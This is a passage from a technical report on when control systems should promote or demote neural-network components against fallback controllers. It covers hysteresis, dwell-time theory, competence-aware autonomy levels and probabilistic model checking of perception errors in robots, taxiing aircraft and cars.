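The network's mistakes now do no harm, and the robot can count catches as well as misses. As before, one attempt in five is dangerous. Row 9 requires a bound of at most 10% on the miss rate, and showing this without a miss takes 29 dangerous cases (0.9²⁹ ≤ 0.05), or about 145 attempts. The network that misses 4.76% of dangerous cases would pass this test only 24% of the time. For a 68% chance of passing, the test has to cover 116 dangerous cases and allow six misses, which takes about 580 attempts. With a limit of 19%, 120 attempts were enough for the same chance. During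 the 580 attempts, the robot makes about 116 moves, compared with about 425 in model mode.

Silent running works only if someone can find out what would have happened if the system had acted on the model's output. The other robot's path shows this fairly well. But if a doctor overrules a model's proposed dose, nobody observes how the patient would have responded to it. In such cases, the designers must either accept some risk to learn whether the model has improved or leave it demoted.

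Even with perfect labels, silent running does not show how the model's actions change later situations. In clear-only mode the robot stands still while others pass, whereas in model mode it drives past them at close range. They may then swerve or stop, which creates encounters that the silent test never included. A steering model has the same problem, because its small errors can carry the vehicle into positions the fallback would never have reached.

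In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a delivery robot on simulated driving by three standard controllers. On a square test track, the trained controller strayed up to 1.375 m from the path, beyond the 1 m limit, while none of the standard controllers strayed more than 0.74 m. A silent test of the trained controller while any of the standard controllers drove that track would have contained no data from so far out.

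Designers can therefore insert a probation mode between silent running and full permission. If the robot consulted the network in half of all encounters, as in the fourth mode considered earlier, 17% of its moves would still end in a collision with the bad network, compared with 20.9% in model mode. The difference is small because the robot would also make fewer safe moves. A low speed limit would probably be better, since the robot could then brake after a wrong prediction.

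### Why one threshold causes chatter

Suppose the controller used the same 19% threshold to demote and promote the network. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that it checked the estimated miss rate, instead of a bound, after every window of 50 dangerous cases. It would demote the network after ten or more misses and promote it after nine or fewer. A network with a true miss rate of exactly 19% has nine or fewer misses in 52% of windows, so the controller would change mode after about half of the windows, even though the network had not changed. Engineers call this rapid switching *chatter*.

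The stricter promotion limit in row 9 is an example of *hysteresis*, which reduces rapid switching. In the table below, the controller still demotes the network at ten misses but promotes it only at five or fewer (10%). The network runs silently while demoted.

| True miss rate | Time in model mode, one threshold | Time in model mode, two thresholds | Mode changes per 100 windows, one threshold | Mode changes per 100 windows, two thresholds |
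|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 93% | 86% | 13 | 12 |
| 15% | 79% | 51% | 33 | 21 |
| 19% | 52% | 12% | 50 | 12 |
| 25% | 16% | 1% | 27 | 1 |

Hysteresis helps most when the network misses 25%. With one threshold, this network would drive the robot 16% of the time because it happens to do well in some windows. The drawback is greatest for networks that are acceptable but not good. One that misses 15% is within the operator's limit but spends half its time demoted. At 12%, hysteresis hardly reduces switching, because the count varies so much between windows that it often crosses both thresholds. Longer windows would reduce this variation, but they also delay demotions.

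### A minimum time in each mode

The controller can also limit switching directly with a *dwell time*, the minimum time it must stay in a mode before leaving it. Jäger and colleagues used one for their delivery robot. The robot's fallback, a simple path-following program limited to 0.5 m/s, takes over if the robot is about to leave the region from which the program can recover.

To set the dwell time, the researchers ran about 1.19 million simulations of the fallback from different starting positions and angles. They counted the robot as recovered once it had stayed within 0.1 m of the path for 1.5 seconds. The slowest recovery in the permitted region took 12.45 seconds, so the fallback keeps control for at least that long.

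This made the robot much slower on the square track. The trained controller alone averaged 0.730 m/s but broke the 1 m limit. With the fallback available, the greatest deviation was 0.708 m and the average speed was 0.492 m/s, almost the same as the fallback's own 0.490 m/s. At that speed the robot covers about 6 m in 12.45 seconds, and the track's straight sections are only 7.5 or 10 m long. After a corner triggered the fallback, little of the next straight was left for the trained controller. Jäger's group also blame the small permitted region for the slowdown. On a gently curving track, the speed hardly changed.

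Recovery could take longer than the 12.45 seconds predicted by the simulations, because the track had sharper turns than they covered. For the same reason, the robot deviated by as much as 0.936 m with a deliberately undertrained controller, although the simulations had predicted at most 0.681 m.

In a follow-up, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed time with a test of the robot's state. The test uses an energy measure *V*, which combines the squares of the robot's errors in position and heading. They prove that the fallback always reduces *V* within a region *V* ≤ *c*. The trained controller regains control once *V* ≤ *αc*, where *α* is a fraction below 1 that provides hysteresis. With *α* = 0.5, the errors must be about 30% smaller than at the edge of the region. The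 robot therefore waits only as long as this recovery takes.

The paper argues that dwell times are unnecessary because the system is stable under any switching inside this region. However, the proof that *V* falls covers the fallback, not the trained controller. After the handover, the robot's safety depends on checking each action the trained controller proposes.

### The average dwell-time theorem

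Dwell times have a basis in control theory, because switching can make a system unstable even if every mode is stable on its own. Engineers show that a mode is stable by finding an energy measure that falls over time. But each mode may have its own measure, and one might give heading errors four times as much weight as another, so the same physical state can have a higher energy just after a switch. If switches come too quickly, the energy rises more at the switches than it falls between them.

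A 1999 theorem by Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, states how slow is slow enough. Suppose that in every mode the energy falls at a rate of at least *λ*, and that a switch multiplies it by at most *μ*. After time *t* and *N* switches,

energy ≤ *μ*^*N* × e^(−*λt*) × starting energy

Now suppose that the number of switches in any period of length *t* is at most *N*₀ + *t*/*τ*. Here *τ* is the *average dwell time*, and the *chatter bound* *N*₀ allows for short bursts. Substituting this for *N* gives

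energy ≤ *μ*^*N*₀ × e^(−(*λ* − ln *μ*/*τ*)*t*) × starting energy

The exponent is negative, and the energy dies away, if

*τ* > ln *μ*/*λ*

Hespanha and Morse prove that a sufficient average dwell time exists for linear modes with a common minimum decay rate, and for nonlinear modes with suitable energy measures. The formula for this dwell time follows from the properties of those measures.

With *μ* = 4 and *λ* = 0.5 per second, the limit is 1.386/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. If the controller switches every 2 seconds, the energy can grow by a factor of 4 × e⁻¹ = 1.47 per switch, or 48 over ten switches. If it switches every 4 seconds, the factor is at most 4 × e⁻² = 0.54, so at most about 0.2% of the energy is left after ten switches. If both modes share one energy measure, *μ* is 1 and the limit is zero. The 2026 path-tracking design is based on this reasoning.

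The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so a system may be stable even when it switches faster than this. But designers who find a safe *fixed* dwell time by some other method cannot assume it is also safe as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025) give a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

The theorem has two limits when applied to machine learning. It requires every mode to be stable, which engineers usually cannot prove for a mode with an unverified model in charge. It also guarantees only stability, which is weaker than safety. Three quick switches could multiply the energy by 64, and the robot may hit something before that energy dies away.

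Hysteresis alone can also produce a long enough average dwell time. Hespanha and Morse analyse a supervisor that keeps a running score of recent errors for each of *m* controllers and switches only when the current controller's score is at least 1 + *h* times the lowest. With bounded noise, this gives an average dwell time of ln(1 + *h*)/(2*λ*′*m*), where *λ*′ determines how quickly old errors lose weight. For three controllers and *λ*′ = 0.05 per second, *h* = 1 gives 2.3 seconds, which is too short for the example above. Raising *h* to 1.5 gives 3.1 seconds, and the supervisor would then keep a controller until its score was 2.5 times the lowest.

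### When a dwell time blocks an urgent demotion

Suppose the drone's controller had to spend at least 2.8 seconds in each mode, and the gap to the leader shrank to 50 m just after a promotion. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap would be only 22 m by the time the controller could switch again. The follower needs 25 m to brake, so it would hit the leader. Hespanha and Morse mention a similar danger in nonlinear systems, where having to keep the wrong controller for a minimum time can let the state grow without limit in finite time.

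Designers usually solve this by applying the dwell time only to promotions. In the 2025 path-tracking robot, the fallback can take over at any moment, and the dwell time delays only switches to the trained controller. Adding a minimum time to row 9 and leaving the demotion rows unchanged would do the same for the warehouse robot.

This exemption affects the stability calculation. If every promotion has to wait *T* seconds after the last demotion, but a demotion can follow a promotion immediately, the controller can make two switches in little more than *T* seconds, so the average dwell time may be as low as *T*/2. To keep it above 2.8 seconds, *T* has to be about 5.6 seconds.

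False alarms also become more disruptive, since each one triggers the full waiting time. For the warehouse robot, a dwell time of a few seconds would make little difference, because collecting the evidence for a promotion already takes hundreds of attempts. A dwell time matters more when the guard tests a fast-changing quantity, such as distance or a confidence score.

### Competence-aware systems

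So far the promotion threshold has been a fixed number, but competence-aware systems learn from human feedback when to use more autonomy. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* describes four levels of autonomy. The charges in the table come from a simulated car in a later version of that work, *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022).

| Level | What the person does | Feedback | Charge for involving the person |
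|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Carries out the action | None | 10 |
| Verified | Approves or rejects the action beforehand | Approval or disapproval | 2, plus 3 for a rejection |
| Supervised | Watches, and takes over if necessary | Override or no override | 1, plus 10 for an override |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | None | 0 |

The system estimates how likely each kind of feedback is for each action in each situation. It then plans a route, actions and levels together to minimise the total expected cost. Suppose the person objects to an action with probability *p*. Counting only the charges in the table, supervised operation costs 1 + 10*p* and asking first costs 2 + 3*p*. Supervision is therefore cheaper as long as *p* is below 1/7, or about 14%. (This leaves out the cost of finding another action after a rejection.)

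Under the same penalties, unsupervised operation always incurs the smallest penalty, because nobody can object. The *autonomy profile* limits the system's choice by listing the levels permitted for each action in each situation. In one simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. Before it entered that lane, the profile permitted only manual control or asking first. Once it was in the lane, stopping to wait for an answer was no longer safe, so the profile permitted manual or supervised operation.

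The system can extend its profile by *gated exploration*, a promotion rule whose guard condition is a person's approval. It occasionally considers a neighbouring level of autonomy, more often if it expects that level to use few resources, but must get approval before trying a level outside the profile.

The convergence theorem states that the system eventually uses the cheapest level in every situation, whatever feedback it expected at the start. The conditions are demanding:

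- The person's reactions are consistent apart from a little noise, and their probabilities depend only on the current situation and do not change over time.
- Every combination of situation and action keeps occurring.
- The system's estimates of the reactions settle down.
- A chain of neighbouring levels leads from the initial profile to the best level, and the person would permit each of them.

The theorem gives no time limit, so the experiments are a better guide to how quickly the system learns. A simulated robot delivered parcels on a campus with road crossings and doors. Over 150 runs of the same delivery, it came to use the best level in nearly 100% of the situations it could still reach, and in about 90% of all situations. In the first run, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions and carried out 41.7% unsupervised. By run 150, it carried out 87.5% unsupervised, left 12.5% to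 the person and no longer asked for approval. This took about 275 pieces of feedback. With random deliveries, it needed about 450 runs and 375 pieces of feedback to get close to 100% in all situations. The car passing the obstacle reached almost 90% with fewer than 60 pieces of feedback.

These are small numbers for a person to provide, but Basich and colleagues simulated all the people. They also varied how consistent the simulated people were. A person with a consistency of 0.8 had to give roughly twice as much feedback as one with 0.9 or 1.0. A person who started at 0.6 and improved by 0.1 after each trip caused little delay.

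### Overrides also measure the person

Overrides are poor labels, and the original paper acknowledges that they reflect the supervisor as well as the machine. It defines competence as a property of the two together, so the same machine counts as less competent if its supervisor underestimates it.

Basich and colleagues simulated three supervisors with different habits. "Cautious" takes over in difficult weather, such as snow, although weather does not affect the simulated car. "Conscientious" takes over when the car is holding up traffic behind it, and "Rushed" takes over when the car waits too long. None of these overrides shows that the car was about to make a mistake. The car's planning model left out the weather and the traffic behind, so it learned to hand over control in many situations that it could have managed.

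Once the car could add these features, it needed fewer than 50 pieces of feedback to use the right level in all or nearly all the situations it visited. In the earlier campus experiment in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, a standard system stayed below 40% on a repeated delivery, while the version that could add features scored more than 40 percentage points higher. But the features only help the system predict *when* "Cautious" will take over, not whether "Cautious" is right.

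Too much trust is more dangerous than too little, because the system treats a lack of overrides as evidence of competence. The method for adding features explicitly assumes that the person knows the machine well enough to prevent any action it cannot perform. That assumption seems too strong for a promotion where a mistake could injure someone. Overrides are reasonable for deciding when to ask for help, but the guard should also require a measured miss rate. Reviewers can relate overrides to the miss rate by replaying a sample of the recordings, some with overrides and some without, to determine whether the machine's action would have failed.

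### Takeovers and mode confusion

A switch to human control also takes time. In a simulator study that Eriksson and Stanton reported in 2017, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over from an automated car when there was no urgency. At the simulated speed of 70 mph, the car travels about 60 m in 1.9 seconds and 800 m in 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were busy with another task took longer, and their times varied more. A rule based on the average driver would therefore fail for many drivers.

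People also lose track of modes. In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus crashed on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators considered it likely that the pilots had confused two autopilot modes. In one, the digits "33" meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, and in the other a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which is far steeper. Each additional mode and each unnoticed change makes such an error more likely.

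The experiments with competence-aware systems cannot show how often a level can change before people get confused, because the simulated people always know the current level. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* deliberately leaves out the process of transferring control. The paper's cost function depends on the previous level, so designers could add a penalty for each change to make the planner switch less often, but they would need trials with real operators to set that penalty. In the later obstacle test, Basich and colleagues removed the level at which the system asks for approval, because asking before every action could be impractical or even dangerous when decisions are seconds apart.

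A demotion should therefore not depend on a quick human response. If the monitor is silent, the warehouse robot changes to clear-only mode by itself and then calls the operator. If the operator takes 25 seconds to answer, the robot loses some time but remains safe. The robot needs the operator only to leave Stopped, where it can wait as long as necessary.

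## Calculating what a rule will do, and choosing the best one

An operator needs to know how a rule's thresholds, dwell times and fallbacks work together, for instance how likely an aircraft is to leave the taxiway during a trip, and whether a different rule would do better. Engineers can find this out by simulation if failures are common. But if one trip in a million ends in failure, they have to simulate several million trips to see even a few failures. *Probabilistic model checking* instead calculates the probability of failure from a model of the system.

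### States, probabilities and queries

The model is often a *discrete-time Markov chain*, which is a finite list of states and the probability of moving from each state to each of the others at the next step. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the machine got there.

Păsăreanu and colleagues built such a chain for an aircraft that steers by TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. They divided the aircraft's position into five ranges (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and its heading into three (left, straight and right), which gives 15 combinations. They also defined two kinds of failure: leaving the taxiway by straying more than 8 m from the centre line, and turning more than 35° away from the line, which would make the aircraft difficult to manoeuvre.

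Engineers then put a query to a program called a probabilistic model checker. The query

P=? [**F** off_taxiway]

means "what is the probability that the aircraft is off the taxiway at some moment?" To answer it, the program starts with a probability of 1 for the initial state, here on the centre line and heading straight. At each step it divides the probability of every state among the possible next states, and it adds up whatever reaches the failure state. The result covers every possible path, including very rare ones. For a run of 30 steps, the model checker PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

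### A confusion matrix in place of the camera

The aircraft's movements and its steering program are easy to describe in such a model. The camera and the 24-layer network are not, because the same position can produce countless different images depending on light and weather. Păsăreanu's group therefore left both out and replaced them with confusion matrices from 11,108 labelled images. The matrix for heading gives these probabilities:

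| True heading | Network's answer: left | Network's answer: straight | Network's answer: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The size of this table depends only on the number of possible answers, so a network with more parameters is no harder to analyse.

Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight. The network classifies the position correctly with probability 84.2% and the heading with probability 67.5%, so both are right in about 57% of cases. In another 4.5%, the network places the aircraft too far right but heading left, and the steering program keeps the aircraft straight because the two errors cancel out. Altogether, the aircraft continues straight with probability 61%, turns right with probability 27% and turns left with probability 12%.

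The aircraft leaves the taxiway soonest if it wrongly turns right and then twice fails to correct its heading. The published probabilities for these three steps are 26.6%, 19.9% and 17.2%, which multiply to 0.91%. The equivalent sequence to the left has a probability of less than 0.01%, because the network is much better at recognising that the aircraft is heading left.

### What the online check changes

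Păsăreanu's group also modelled the online check described earlier, which rejects an image if values inside the network match a pattern linked to large errors. In the model, an image passes with probability 82.1%. If an image fails, the system takes another reading, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. In this report's terms, aborting is a demotion, and the guard is "ten consecutive checks have failed".

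The check makes each of the three mistakes less likely, at 23.7%, 14.9% and 11.1%, so the path to the right now has a probability of 0.39%. The paper plots the results for runs of different lengths. Multiplying out its published probabilities gives these approximate figures:

| Failure | Moves | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far | 3 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
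| Leaves the taxiway | 29 | 21% | 14% |
| Turns too far | 29 | 25% | 13% |

The check roughly halves the risk in short runs and still helps in longer ones. The absolute figures are far too high for a real aircraft, partly because the model is coarse. With only three headings, every correction is a large turn, and a single wrong answer can change the aircraft's course completely. The comparison between the two columns is therefore more informative than either column alone.

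All these figures depend on error rates estimated from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu's group used a tool called FACT to turn the image counts into confidence intervals for the final probabilities. The intervals were narrower with the check than without it. For the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves, a standard approximation from the same counts gives 95% intervals of about 0.8% to 1.0% without the check and 0.3% to 0.5% with it. These two intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

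Calculating intervals is much harder than calculating a single figure. FACT could not handle more than three moves within two hours, and even then the researchers had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data. For one query on a shorter run, including those errors raised the computing time from 6 to 141 seconds and hardly changed the result. But even though the network never mistook the far right for the left in 629 images, by the rule of three it could still do so up to about 0.5% of the time.

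### When ten readings are really one

This analysis assumes that the mix of images stays the same over time, an assumption Păsăreanu and colleagues state explicitly, and that each reading is drawn independently from that mix. Both assumptions are a greater concern than the sampling error.

If readings are independent, three checks in a row fail with probability 0.179³, or about 0.6%, and ten in a row fail about once in 30 million decisions. But a second image taken a moment later from almost the same place will usually look like the first, so if low sun made the first check fail, it will probably make the second fail too. At the extreme, if all readings at a given moment have the same result, all ten checks fail in 17.9% of decisions, as often as a single check does.

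The result changes even in a milder case, where glare blinds the camera completely in 2% of decisions and the checks fail independently in the rest, just often enough to keep the overall failure rate at 17.9%.

| Failed checks before aborting | Probability of aborting, independent readings | Probability of aborting, with glare |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.000003% | 2.0% |

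The assumption also affects the choice of threshold. If readings are independent, a limit of three failures would needlessly abort about 15% of runs of 29 decisions, so a limit of ten looks much better. With glare, most aborts are justified, and waiting for ten failures mainly delays them. To find out which case applies, engineers need recorded sequences in which they can measure how long failures last, because a test set of separate images doesn't contain that information.

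The pass rate also depends on what the aircraft is doing. In the published counts, 94.8% of images pass when the aircraft is heading left but only 78.7% when it is heading straight. Even if the readings were independent, the chance of three failures in a row would range from 0.01% to 1%. The paper mentions that a separate pass rate for each state would be more precise.

### Letting the computation choose the rule

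So far the calculation has evaluated a rule that someone had already written. Since each evaluation takes a fraction of a second, a program can also evaluate thousands of candidate rules and keep the best. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, describe a method for this called DeepDECS. It works as follows:

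1. Engineers write a Markov chain of the machine as if its perception were perfect, leaving the controller's decisions open.
2. As described earlier, they split the test dataset by the results of one or more online checks and build a separate confusion matrix for each part.
3. A program inserts the error rates into the chain. The controller in the new model no longer has access to the true situation, only to the network's answer and the results of the checks.
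4. A search program tries different decisions for each combination of answer and check result, and discards every rule that breaks a limit.
5. From the remaining rules it keeps those that are *Pareto-optimal*, which means that no other rule is better on one objective without being worse on another.

For the warehouse robot, the limit was a probability of at least 0.9 of completing the journey without a collision. The two objectives were to raise that probability further and to shorten the journey. With a check that requires a confidence score of at least 0.8, the test cases divided like this:

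| Check | True situation | Network predicts a collision | Network predicts a safe move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Collision course | 2,302 | 180 |
| Passed | Safe | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| Failed | Collision course | 2,786 | 353 |
| Failed | Safe | 8,447 | 8,571 |

In this dataset, 0.7% of the "safe" predictions that passed the check were wrong, compared with 4.0% of those that failed it. The controller can therefore treat two identical predictions differently if one passed the check and the other failed.

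The paper's formula gives the right probabilities for reproducing the calculation, but its worked example does not. The example divides 2,302 by the 2,482 collision courses that passed the check, which gives 93%. The formula divides 2,302 by all 5,621 collision courses, which gives 41%. The 41% figure is the right one for the model because the probabilities of the four possible outcomes for a collision course add up to 100% only when the denominator is all collision courses.

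The simplified robot with the same traffic as before shows what the check contributes:

| Rule | Collisions per move | Attempts per move |
|---|---|---|
| Move on every "safe" prediction | 2.8% | 1.5 |
| Move on a random 17% of "safe" predictions | 1.2% | 3.5 |
| Move only on "safe" predictions that passed the check | 1.2% | 1.8 |

Without the check, the robot can become safer only by ignoring good and bad predictions alike, and it needs about twice as many attempts to reach the same level of safety as it can with the check.

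The full search confirmed this pattern. It varied the probability of waiting from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each combination, so one check with two results gives 11⁴, or 14,641, candidate rules. The best rules with a check came closer than the best rules without one to what a robot with perfect perception could achieve. Calinescu's group also tested the robustness check described earlier. Using both checks brought the results closer still, but the second check added much less than the first. In an earlier version of the group's work, with different data and a limit of 0.75, the average distance from the perfect-perception results was 0.20 with no check, 0.14 and 0.13 with one, and 0.11 with both.

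The group also designed controllers as if the network were always right. The controllers' actual results differed from the predictions, and only two of the rules calculated to be best for the robot met the limit. So the confusion matrices matter even if a system has no online check.

In the earlier version, the researchers ran the chosen rules in their simulator on 100 journeys of each length (100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints). The difference between the predicted and simulated results shrank quickly as the journeys got longer. This supports the arithmetic, but the training and test data came from the same simulator, so the experiment could not show how the rules would work in a real warehouse.

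### Choosing alerts for a driver

The second application is a self-driving car that may ask the driver to take over. A network uses eye movements, heart rate and data from the car to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller can respond with any combination of a light, a sound and a vibration, which gives eight options including no alert. The data came from people in a driving simulator.

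The earlier version lists the model's numbers. Every four seconds, a semi-attentive driver adds 1 point of risk and an inattentive driver adds 4. Alerts add nuisance points, with more if the driver was already paying attention, so using all three adds 20 points for an attentive driver and 6 otherwise. Over a 45-minute trip, expected risk must not exceed 100 points and expected nuisance 6,000.

A risk of 100 is equivalent to 100 seconds of complete inattention during the trip. People decide whether that is acceptable, and the search takes their decision as given. It also treats 100 seconds in one stretch as no worse than 25 separate lapses of four seconds, although the long stretch seems considerably more dangerous.

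Two checks give 12 combinations of prediction and check results, and so up to 8¹² (almost 69 billion) possible rules. The researchers therefore used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best rules found so far. It tried up to 200,000 rules in five hours on five processors. The model checker calculates the risk and nuisance of each rule tried, so the limits still hold in the model, but the search may have missed better rules.

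The confidence check helped more here than the robustness check. In the earlier version, the average distance from the perfect-perception results was 300 with no check, 48 with the confidence check, 78 with the robustness check and 41 with both. These distances appear to combine risk and nuisance in their original units, so they mostly reflect nuisance, which runs into the thousands. When the group designed controllers assuming the network was always right, none of the resulting rules met both limits.

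Running both checks took about 110 milliseconds per prediction on a laptop, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for the confidence check alone in the faster case. The combined time is short enough for a driver-monitoring system that has up to 30 seconds to establish that the driver is unavailable. A system that must brake within a fraction of a second might have to do without the slower check.

### More checks and less data

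Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available rule worse. The search can choose a rule that ignores the check if it is useless, or one that does the opposite of what the check indicates if it is always wrong.

The proof assumes that the error rates are exact, but every additional check divides the same test data into smaller parts. In the robot's dataset, the 180 most dangerous errors determine how far the robot can rely on a "safe" prediction that passed the check. If two more checks split these errors into four groups, one group might contain only a few, and its estimated error rate could be low by chance. The search would then favour rules that rely on that group, because it selects the rules with the best estimated performance. Designers can reduce this problem by using upper bounds instead of point estimates, and by testing the chosen rule on data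 not used in the search.

The paper also proves that any result a controller can achieve with imperfect perception is possible with perfect perception. If designers run the search before training a network and find no acceptable rule even for a machine with perfect perception, a better network will not help, and they have to change the machine or the limits.

Both applications choose actions, such as waiting or sounding an alert, rather than modes. The same search could choose an autonomy controller's promotion and demotion thresholds if the Markov chain also included the current mode and the condition of the network. But engineers would then need to know how often a good network becomes a bad one, which they cannot learn from a single test dataset. DeepDECS also assumes that the data remain representative. Calinescu's group give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer that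 then has to work in snow, and suggest that a monitor should restart the process with new data.

### Recomputing the rule during operation

Fan and Lin built a system that does this. Their monitor checks the robot's network after every 1,250 cases. If the window average has fallen too far, the system retrains the network and measures its error rates again. It then puts the new rates into the Markov chain and searches for a new controller, selecting the safest rule whose expected time per move is at most 15.

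The experiments were a hard test for the original network because its training data came from a tiny region around a single point in the range of possible inputs. The other robot's position and movement varied over the whole range in one experiment and drifted from region to region in the second. Each simulation covered about 150,000 moves. "Safety" in the table is the share of moves without a collision.

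| Experiment | Method | Accuracy | Safety | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range | Retraining and recomputing | 85.9% | 90.5% | 11.9 |
| Whole range | No repair | 68.6% | 78.6% | 11.8 |
| Whole range | Random guessing | 50.1% | 81.2% | 14.3 |
| Drifting | Retraining and recomputing | 80.2% | 91.3% | 12.0 |
| Drifting | No repair | 70.6% | 82.5% | 11.8 |
| Drifting | Random guessing | 50.0% | 84.1% | 14.4 |

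Repair roughly halved the number of collisions and hardly slowed the robot. It also brought average safety just above the required 90%. Without repair, the network was more accurate than random guessing but less safe. This is possible because random guessing predicts a collision in half of all encounters, so the robot waits more often, as its longer times show. This result is another reason to base a guard on missed collisions rather than accuracy.

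Even with repair, average accuracy stayed below the 90% that triggers retraining. The system may therefore have spent much of its time in repair, with the previous network still in control. Safety was above 90% only on average, and performance fluctuated during repair in the drifting experiment. Fan and Lin do not report how much the results would vary if they repeated the experiments.

The paper's calculated figures need more caution than its simulated ones. The simplified robot, which uses the paper's printed parameters, comes close to the paper's 78.78% chance of avoiding a collision after a shift. Before the shift, it gives 98.7% instead of the paper's 93.51%, so the 93.51% must depend on something missing from the paper. For random guessing, the simplified robot gives 83.3%, which lies between the two simulated results.

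The method also needs the true answer for every case in the window, since accuracy is the share of predictions that match it. A simulator can supply these answers, but a real robot that waits gets them only if it tracks the other machine. Another possible problem is that Fan and Lin add the old network's mistakes to the datasets for retraining and for measuring the new confusion matrix. This helps the new network learn from the mistakes, but a test set with extra difficult cases no longer represents the robot's normal work. The recomputed controller may then be more cautious than necessary, or rely on wrong estimates of how often each kind of error occurs.

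Each repair produces a controller that nobody has reviewed, so it is unclear whether anyone could certify it in advance. Designers who want to keep a fixed rule have to allow for changing conditions before the machine enters service.

### One matrix for each condition

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* gives each environment condition its own confusion matrix. Accuracy can differ greatly between conditions. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of images in a bright dataset but only 53.87% in a dark one.

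Using a single matrix for both conditions can seriously underestimate the risk. Suppose half of all trips take place in bright light and half in the dark. The average error rate is 27.4%, so a single matrix gives a 2.1% chance (0.274³) of three wrong headings in a row. But the light usually stays the same during three readings, so the chance is 0.07% on bright trips and 9.8% on dark ones, or 4.9% on average. Separate matrices show that errors cluster in the dark, although they still treat the readings within each condition as independent.

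The method describes a trip as a series of *scenarios*, each with one condition and a fixed number of steps. For each scenario, a program calculates two things: the probability of failure from every possible starting state, and where the aircraft is likely to be at the end if it has not failed. If these are *b*₁ and *A*₁ for the first scenario and *b*₂ and *A*₂ for the second, the probability of failure over both is

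*b*₁ + *A*₁*b*₂

The aircraft either fails in the first scenario, or survives it and fails in the second, starting from wherever the first left it. Engineers can reuse the results for "ten steps in bright light" in any trip that contains such a stretch, without analysing the whole trip again.

The calculation also works backwards, from the highest acceptable probability of failure to the starting conditions that are safe enough. Those conditions can serve directly as a guard. In the earlier TaxiNet model, for example, an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight has a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves. One that is already far to the right and heading right has a 17% chance of leaving it on the next move alone. With a limit of 1%, the controller could hand steering to the network in the first case but not in the second.

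Designers often cannot know in which order conditions will occur, so the paper adds proof rules that bound the risk for any order. The basic reasoning is like induction. Suppose each scenario that starts with the aircraft in a good position has at most a 0.5% chance of failing, and otherwise ends with the aircraft in a good position. Then a sequence of 20 scenarios, in any order, has at most a 10% chance of failure.

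This relaxes the assumption of a fixed mix of images, but only for conditions that an expert has listed and someone has collected data for. A wet taxiway at dusk, for example, may fit neither the bright dataset nor the dark one. The mix also still has to stay the same within each condition.

### Ranges instead of exact error rates

A confusion matrix can mislead even in familiar conditions. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two causes. The first is limited data, which the confidence intervals for TaxiNet also addressed. The second is that a model groups many situations into one state, although the network performs better in some than in others.

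Suppose a car's model has a single state for any obstacle between 20 and 40 metres away. The network detects 95% of obstacles at 20 metres but only 60% at 40 metres, and most of the test images show obstacles at close range. The matrix might then give a detection rate of 90% for the whole state. But a car approaching an obstacle always enters this state at 40 metres, where the rate is only 60%, and every missed detection there delays braking. The model would overestimate the car's safety, and collecting more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

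Cleaveland's group replace each exact probability with a range. They use logistic regression to estimate how detection changes within a state, then widen the resulting range to allow for limited data. This makes the model an *interval Markov decision process*, in which each probability may lie anywhere within its range. The model checker looks for the combination of probabilities that makes the system least safe. In the example, it would have to consider detection rates down to 60% or slightly lower.

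The researchers prove that, with high probability, the calculated safety is no higher than the true safety. They tested the method on an automatic braking system, once with artificial perception and once with the YOLO11 object detector in a driving simulator. The method's safety estimates were conservative in both tests, while simpler models sometimes overestimated safety.

This guarantee comes with a more pessimistic result. If the ranges are wide, the calculation may reject a safe rule, and the machine will then hand over to its fallback more often than necessary. For a demotion rule, this is usually a better mistake than accepting an unsafe rule, and designers can correct it by collecting more data or dividing the states more finely.

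The ranges do not cover conditions missing from the data. If all the test images show dry roads, even a wide 95% interval describes only the uncertainty about dry roads. Designers could combine the two approaches by calculating a separate range for each condition in the data and letting the monitor demote the model whenever it cannot match the current conditions to any of those.

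## How much testing the switching adds

The calculations so far assume that the controller's code follows its rule. To check this, engineers have to test the switches between the model and the fallback as well as each one separately, because some faults appear only during a switch. For a small rule, checking the switching logic takes a few hundred short tests, but showing that the whole system rarely fails can take decades.

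### Counting the cases

A controller with *m* modes can have up to *m*(*m* − 1) direct transitions, which is 6 for three modes and 20 for five. With *k* yes-or-no inputs, there are *m* × 2^*k* combinations of mode and inputs, so three modes and six inputs give 192. The warehouse robot has four inputs, one with five possible values, which gives the 120 cases in the completeness check.

That check covered the table, whereas tests run the code, whose behaviour may also depend on what happened earlier. With 40 possible inputs at each step, there are about 10¹⁶ different sequences of ten steps. That is too many to run, so each test method selects some of them.

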